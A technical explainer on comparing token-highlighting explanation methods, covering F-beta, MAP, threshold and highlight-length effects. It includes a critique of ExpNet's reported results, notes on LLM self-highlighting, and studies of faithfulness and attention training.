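A more direct experiment would show moderators two versions of the same highlights, one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and the other with these figures reversed. Both have an F1 of 0.64. F0.5 is 0.78 for the precise version and 0.55 for the complete one, and F2 reverses these scores. If moderators made faster and more accurate decisions with the complete version, a beta above 1 would suit their work. The human marks would have to be comprehensive for the test to be fair, because otherwise some highlights counted as wrong would be real evidence that helped the moderators.

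## Comparing explanation methods: what to report and what it shows

One explanation method can get a higher F1 than another because it ranks the tokens better, stops at a better point in each document, or simply highlights more text. Telling which of these happened takes a few numbers in addition to F1.

### Ranking, threshold and length

Suppose a document has 100 tokens, 12 of which are evidence. Method X highlights its ten highest-scoring tokens and gets five right, for an F1 of 0.455. Method Y also highlights its top ten and gets six right, for an F1 of 0.545. Because the lengths are equal, Y's higher F1 means that it ranked more evidence in its top ten. F1 at equal length compares the two rankings at a single cutoff, while MAP compares them over their full length.

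Now suppose Y ranks the tokens exactly as X does but highlights its top 20, eight of which are evidence. Y's F1 is 0.50, higher than X's, even though only 40% of its highlighted tokens are evidence, against 50% for X. X has the higher F0.5, 0.48 to 0.43. The two methods have the same average precision, so Y's higher F1 must come from highlighting more tokens, 20% of the total against 10% for X.

A better threshold is harder to spot because it can raise F1 even when two methods have the same MAP and highlight rate. Suppose there are two 100-token reviews, one with 4 evidence tokens and one with 16, and two methods that both rank all the evidence first. X highlights 10 tokens in each review and gets 14 of its 20 right, for a pooled F1 of 0.70. Y highlights as many tokens as each review has evidence, 4 in one and 16 in the other, and gets all 20 right, for an F1 of 1. Both methods have a MAP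 of 1 and a highlight rate of 10%.

Researchers can estimate this loss by comparing a method's F-score with its matched-length score, which is the score it gets when it highlights as much of each document as the annotators did. X's matched-length score is 1, so its threshold lowered its F-score by 0.30.

### Scores without a natural threshold

LIME, SHAP and most gradient methods leave the threshold to the researcher, so their F1 partly depends on that choice. Comparing these methods by MAP or at the same highlight rate is fairer. Using several rates, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, is better than using one, because a method that finds the two most obvious words may do badly at finding the next ten.

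Rules meant to equalize highlight length can fail. *Learning to Explain* compares a new method, ExpNet, with twelve established explanation methods and a baseline that marks tokens at random. Each established method highlights its top K tokens, where K is the average number of marked words in the dataset's training texts. K is 3 for the SST-2 review excerpts, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA. CoLA is a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, and the comparison uses only the ungrammatical ones.

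On CoLA, 15 tokens were nearly the whole sentence. The twelve methods had recalls between 0.88 and 1, and their ratios of recall to precision show that they highlighted more than four times as many tokens as the annotators did. Several found every evidence token with a precision of about 0.215. Evidence therefore makes up at most about 21.5% of the tokens, and highlighting every token would give an F1 of at most about 0.35. The twelve F1 scores range from 0.323 to 0.356, so they are almost no help in judging which method is best at finding grammatical errors.

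In one CoLA example, the key word was "hoped", and ten of the methods highlighted the full sentence. *Learning to Explain* presents this as a failure to isolate the error. But a rule that highlights 15 tokens would highlight all of any sentence with 15 tokens or fewer, however well the method ranked them.

The random baseline has a published F1 of 0.387 on CoLA, higher than any of the twelve methods. But marking tokens at random can't, on average, have a higher F1 than marking all of them, so this figure was probably calculated by counting tokens or evidence differently.

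Even on HateXplain, where K was more reasonable, the methods highlighted different numbers of words. Raw attention weights highlighted half as many words as the annotators marked. Full LRP, which passes the classifier's output score backward through the network, highlighted about three-quarters as many. Two methods with the same K can highlight different numbers of words because pieces of a single word can take up several of the nine places, and the rule skips tokens with negative scores. Researchers should therefore measure the highlight rate on the finished highlights.

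### A scored method against a model with its own cut-off

ExpNet is a small neural network that uses BERT's attention weights to estimate how likely a person is to mark each token. It has a built-in cut-off of 0.5 and highlights every token that scores above it, or the top-scoring token if none does. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer, two from each of the 12 attention heads. Each pair contains the attention from the special start token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. In each test, ExpNet learned from marked texts in two of the datasets and then highlighted texts from the third.

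*Learning to Explain* argues that F1 is a suitable metric because it penalizes both missed evidence and spurious highlights. ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three datasets, and the next table compares it with the strongest other methods. The table's relative lengths and F0.5 scores are calculated from the published precision and recall. GAE combines attention weights with their gradients, and Grad-CAM weights each token's internal representation by its gradient.

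| | Length compared with the human marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | | | | | |
| ExpNet | 2.3 | 0.285 | 0.660 | 0.398 | 0.322 |
| GAE | 0.8 | 0.391 | 0.316 | 0.350 | 0.373 |
| LIME | 0.7 | 0.408 | 0.301 | 0.347 | 0.381 |
| **CoLA** | | | | | |
| ExpNet | 2.0 | 0.349 | 0.707 | 0.468 | 0.388 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.6 | 0.216 | 0.987 | 0.356 | 0.256 |
| **HateXplain** | | | | | |
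| ExpNet | 1.0 | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6 | 0.521 | 0.320 | 0.396 | 0.463 |

On SST-2, ExpNet has the highest F1, but it highlights more than twice as many words as the annotators did, and nine of the twelve other methods have higher precision. LIME ranks first on F0.5, and ExpNet drops to eighth. On HateXplain, ExpNet's lead falls from 0.077 on F1 to 0.005 on F0.5. Its highlights there are about as long as the human ones, while Grad-CAM's are too short. Only on CoLA, where the other methods marked nearly everything, is ExpNet's lead larger on F0.5 than on F1.

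The AUROC results help to separate how well a method ranks words from where it sets its cut-off for highlighting. ExpNet's AUROC is above 0.7 on every dataset and the highest on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods do slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. So ExpNet probably ranks the words best on SST-2, but its cut-off there is too low for a reader who cares mostly about precision. On CoLA and HateXplain, its F1 lead probably comes mainly from where each method set its cut-off.

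*Learning to Explain* interprets these results to mean that ExpNet is good at selecting the right set of words and some gradient methods are good at ordering them. The results are equally consistent with the gradient methods having poor thresholds. AUROC was also computed by ranking the tokens from all the texts together, which may have helped ExpNet. A single ranking suits a method whose scores are probabilities and may hurt methods whose scores vary in size from text to text.

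ExpNet had another advantage, because it learned from marked words and the twelve methods did not. People had marked the HateXplain texts, and a language model had marked the training texts for SST-2 and CoLA. But this training can't explain the whole lead. Another network learned from the same marks, using BERT's internal representations instead of its attention weights, and its F1 was only 0.352 on SST-2, 0.198 on CoLA and 0.334 on HateXplain.

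For a fairer comparison, researchers would report MAP for every method and compute the F-scores twice. The first set would use ExpNet's own cut-off and, for each of the other methods, a threshold tuned on the same development texts. The second set would use the same highlight length for every method. If ExpNet led only in the first set, developers could still have a good reason to use it, because a built-in threshold that works on a new task means they don't have to mark texts to tune one.

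### Language models that mark their own evidence

A developer can also ask a large language model to label a text and list the words that support the label. These words come without scores, so there is no ranking from which to compute MAP and no threshold to adjust. The model determines how much to highlight, and changing the prompt can change the amount.

The training marks for ExpNet came from prompts of this kind. They told a language model to predict the label, highlight the words that justified it and briefly explain its reasoning. The comparison covered three older models:

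| | SST-2, token F1 | CoLA, token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.37 |

These scores do not show why GPT-3.5 Turbo did so badly on CoLA. It may have chosen the wrong words, marked too few, or marked most of each sentence, which would give an F1 of about 0.35 on the test sentences. The highlight rate would help distinguish these cases. *Learning to Explain* also gives precision and recall for the selected Sonnet prompt, which imply that Sonnet marked about 8% more words than people did on CoLA and about a third more on SST-2.

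To compare such a model with LIME, a researcher can take as many of LIME's top-ranked words as the language model marks. Suppose a 30-word text has 4 evidence words and the language model marks 6 words, including 3 of the 4, for an F1 of 0.60. LIME's top four words include two evidence words, for an F1 of 0.50. If LIME's top six include a third, its F1 is also 0.60, and the language model led only because it marked more words. Unlike matched-length scoring, this procedure doesn't require knowing how many words the annotators marked, so a developer could use the same rule on new texts.

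A prompt can also ask for a fixed number of words, although the researcher still has to count how many the model returns. Another option is to ask for a score for every word, which would let the researcher compute MAP, but there will be ties if the model gives many words the same round number. A third option is to repeat the request many times and score each word by how often the model marks it.

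The researcher also has to match the quoted words to positions in the text. If a review contains "great" twice and the model lists it once, the researcher can count the first use, both, or the one that gives the better score, but the last choice inflates the result. Models sometimes change a word or quote one that isn't in the text, and dropping these words without reporting it makes precision look better than it was.

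*Mind the Gap* studies language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models explained their previous output, in one version by extracting words from the input. These explanations largely correlated with human judgment but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning, so a high F1 for a language model's own highlight is weak evidence about how it reached its answer.

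### A minimum report

A comparison of highlights should include at least the following:

- the evidence rate of the test documents
- the highlight rate of each method
- precision and recall
- an F-beta score, with the reason for choosing that beta
- MAP, if the methods produce scores, next to the MAP of random scores on the same documents
- the same F-beta score for highlighting every token
- the averaging rule, including what happens to documents without evidence
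- the spread over training runs

In the example of the 100-token document with 12 evidence tokens, MAP cannot be computed for Models A and B because they output only masks. If readers want a quick reason for the label, irrelevant words are worse than missing ones, so a beta of 0.5 is reasonable.

| | Model A | Model B | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rate | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Highlight rate | 90% | 10% | 100% |
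| Precision | 0.122 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Recall | 0.917 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| F0.5 | 0.148 | 0.192 | 0.146 |
| F1, for comparison | 0.216 | 0.182 | 0.214 |
| Averaging | one document | one document | one document |
| Spread over runs | unknown | unknown | none |

The highlight rates and the last column show A's problem. B looks better than A, but a single document gives no good reason to think that B does better than chance, because a random choice of ten tokens would include at least two of the 12 evidence tokens about 34% of the time.

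The number of documents therefore matters as well as the number of training runs. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to draw a new test set from the existing documents, allowing repeats, compute the difference between the two methods on it, and repeat this about a thousand times. The spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on which documents were in the test set.

The difference between two methods' scores is more informative than a separate range for each. On SST-2, the 95% confidence intervals for F1 are 0.374 to 0.422 for ExpNet and 0.320 to 0.380 for GAE. They overlap slightly, but ExpNet could still be reliably ahead, because both methods highlighted the same texts, and a text that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

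### When the metrics disagree

If one method leads on F1 and another on F0.5, the F1 leader always has the higher recall, the lower precision and the longer highlight. This holds for a single document or for pooled counts, but not necessarily for averages over documents. The useful question is then at what beta the order changes. F-beta can also be written as:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) / (1/precision + beta²/recall)

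Setting the scores of two methods equal gives the beta at which they tie:

beta² = (1/P1 − 1/P2) / (1/R2 − 1/R1)

P1 and R1 are the precision and recall of the method with the longer highlight, and P2 and R2 are those of the other method. The result is 0.805 for A and B, as found earlier, about 0.77 for ExpNet and LIME on SST-2, and about 0.47 for ExpNet and Grad-CAM on HateXplain. Publishing this number lets readers apply their own preference between precision and recall. A reader would choose Grad-CAM on HateXplain only if they favored precision more than F0.5 does, but a mild preference for precision is enough to choose LIME on SST-2.

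When MAP and an F-score disagree, the threshold is the first thing to check. A higher threshold would probably have helped Weighted Soft Attention on single sentences, where its ranking was good, but not on whole essays, where its ranking was close to random.

Some reversals in the ranking of explanation methods come from the scoring, for example from the averaging rule or from incomplete human annotations. If the gap between two methods is smaller than the spread over runs, their order could easily change in another experiment.

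### Agreement with people and faithfulness

Even a method that leads on every metric may misrepresent what the classifier used, because the human marks stay the same even when different classifiers need different words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* with four language models and six datasets, training each model three times per task.

They measured sufficiency as the drop in the model's probability for the correct label when it reads only the words that people marked instead of the whole text. Zero means that the marked words are enough, so this scale runs opposite to the one on which Carton and colleagues' album example scored 0.005. BERT generally became less confident when it saw only the marked words, while ModernBERT, a newer relative, generally became more confident. Despite this difference, a highlight that copied the human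 marks would have an F1 of 1 for both models.

Kamp and colleagues also trained models to find the words people had marked and scored the models with token F1. Overall, these scores were unrelated to sufficiency, so a high token F1 did not show that the marked words contained what a classifier needed.

Another of their results is less informative than it appears, because part of it follows from the subtraction used to calculate sufficiency. They expected classifiers to be right more often when the marked words were sufficient. Instead, the 10% of texts where the surrounding words mattered most usually had more correct predictions than the 10% where they mattered least. If the correct label's probability drops by more than 0.5 when the surrounding words are removed, it must have been above 0.5 for the whole text, so the prediction was correct. If it rises by more than 0.5, it must have started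 below 0.5, so the prediction was wrong if there are only two labels.

Sufficiency is an imperfect test because a model can behave oddly when it sees a few words without the rest of their sentence. *Learning to Explain* uses problems of this kind to argue that agreement with people is the more principled standard when the stakes are high. Agreement may be the better standard for choosing highlights that people find clear, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, even though faithfulness tests are flawed.

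Language models' explanations of their own answers are even harder to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates these explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it produced the answer. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit them, partly because the models are so sensitive to changes in the input. However, Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and others in which feature attributions were more faithful than prompted explanations and agreed better with human marks.

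Training can also bring a model's attention closer to human rationales without an obvious change in how the model decides. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, trained BERT and a related model to direct their attention to the words that people had marked. The attention patterns changed, but SHAP explanations of the same models did not change to match. Training attention on randomly chosen words often improved classification about as much as training it on the marked words. A better match between attention and human marks is therefore poor evidence that a model's way of deciding has changed. These results don't prove that it stayed the same, because SHAP only estimates what a model uses.

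An experiment with a planted clue gives stronger evidence, because the researcher knows what the model could have learned. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 movie reviews so that exclamation marks appeared in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They tested the models on reviews with the clue reversed. When the clue was strong, training attention on words people had highlighted made the models less sensitive to it than training attention on random words did. So human highlights can sometimes change what a model relies on.
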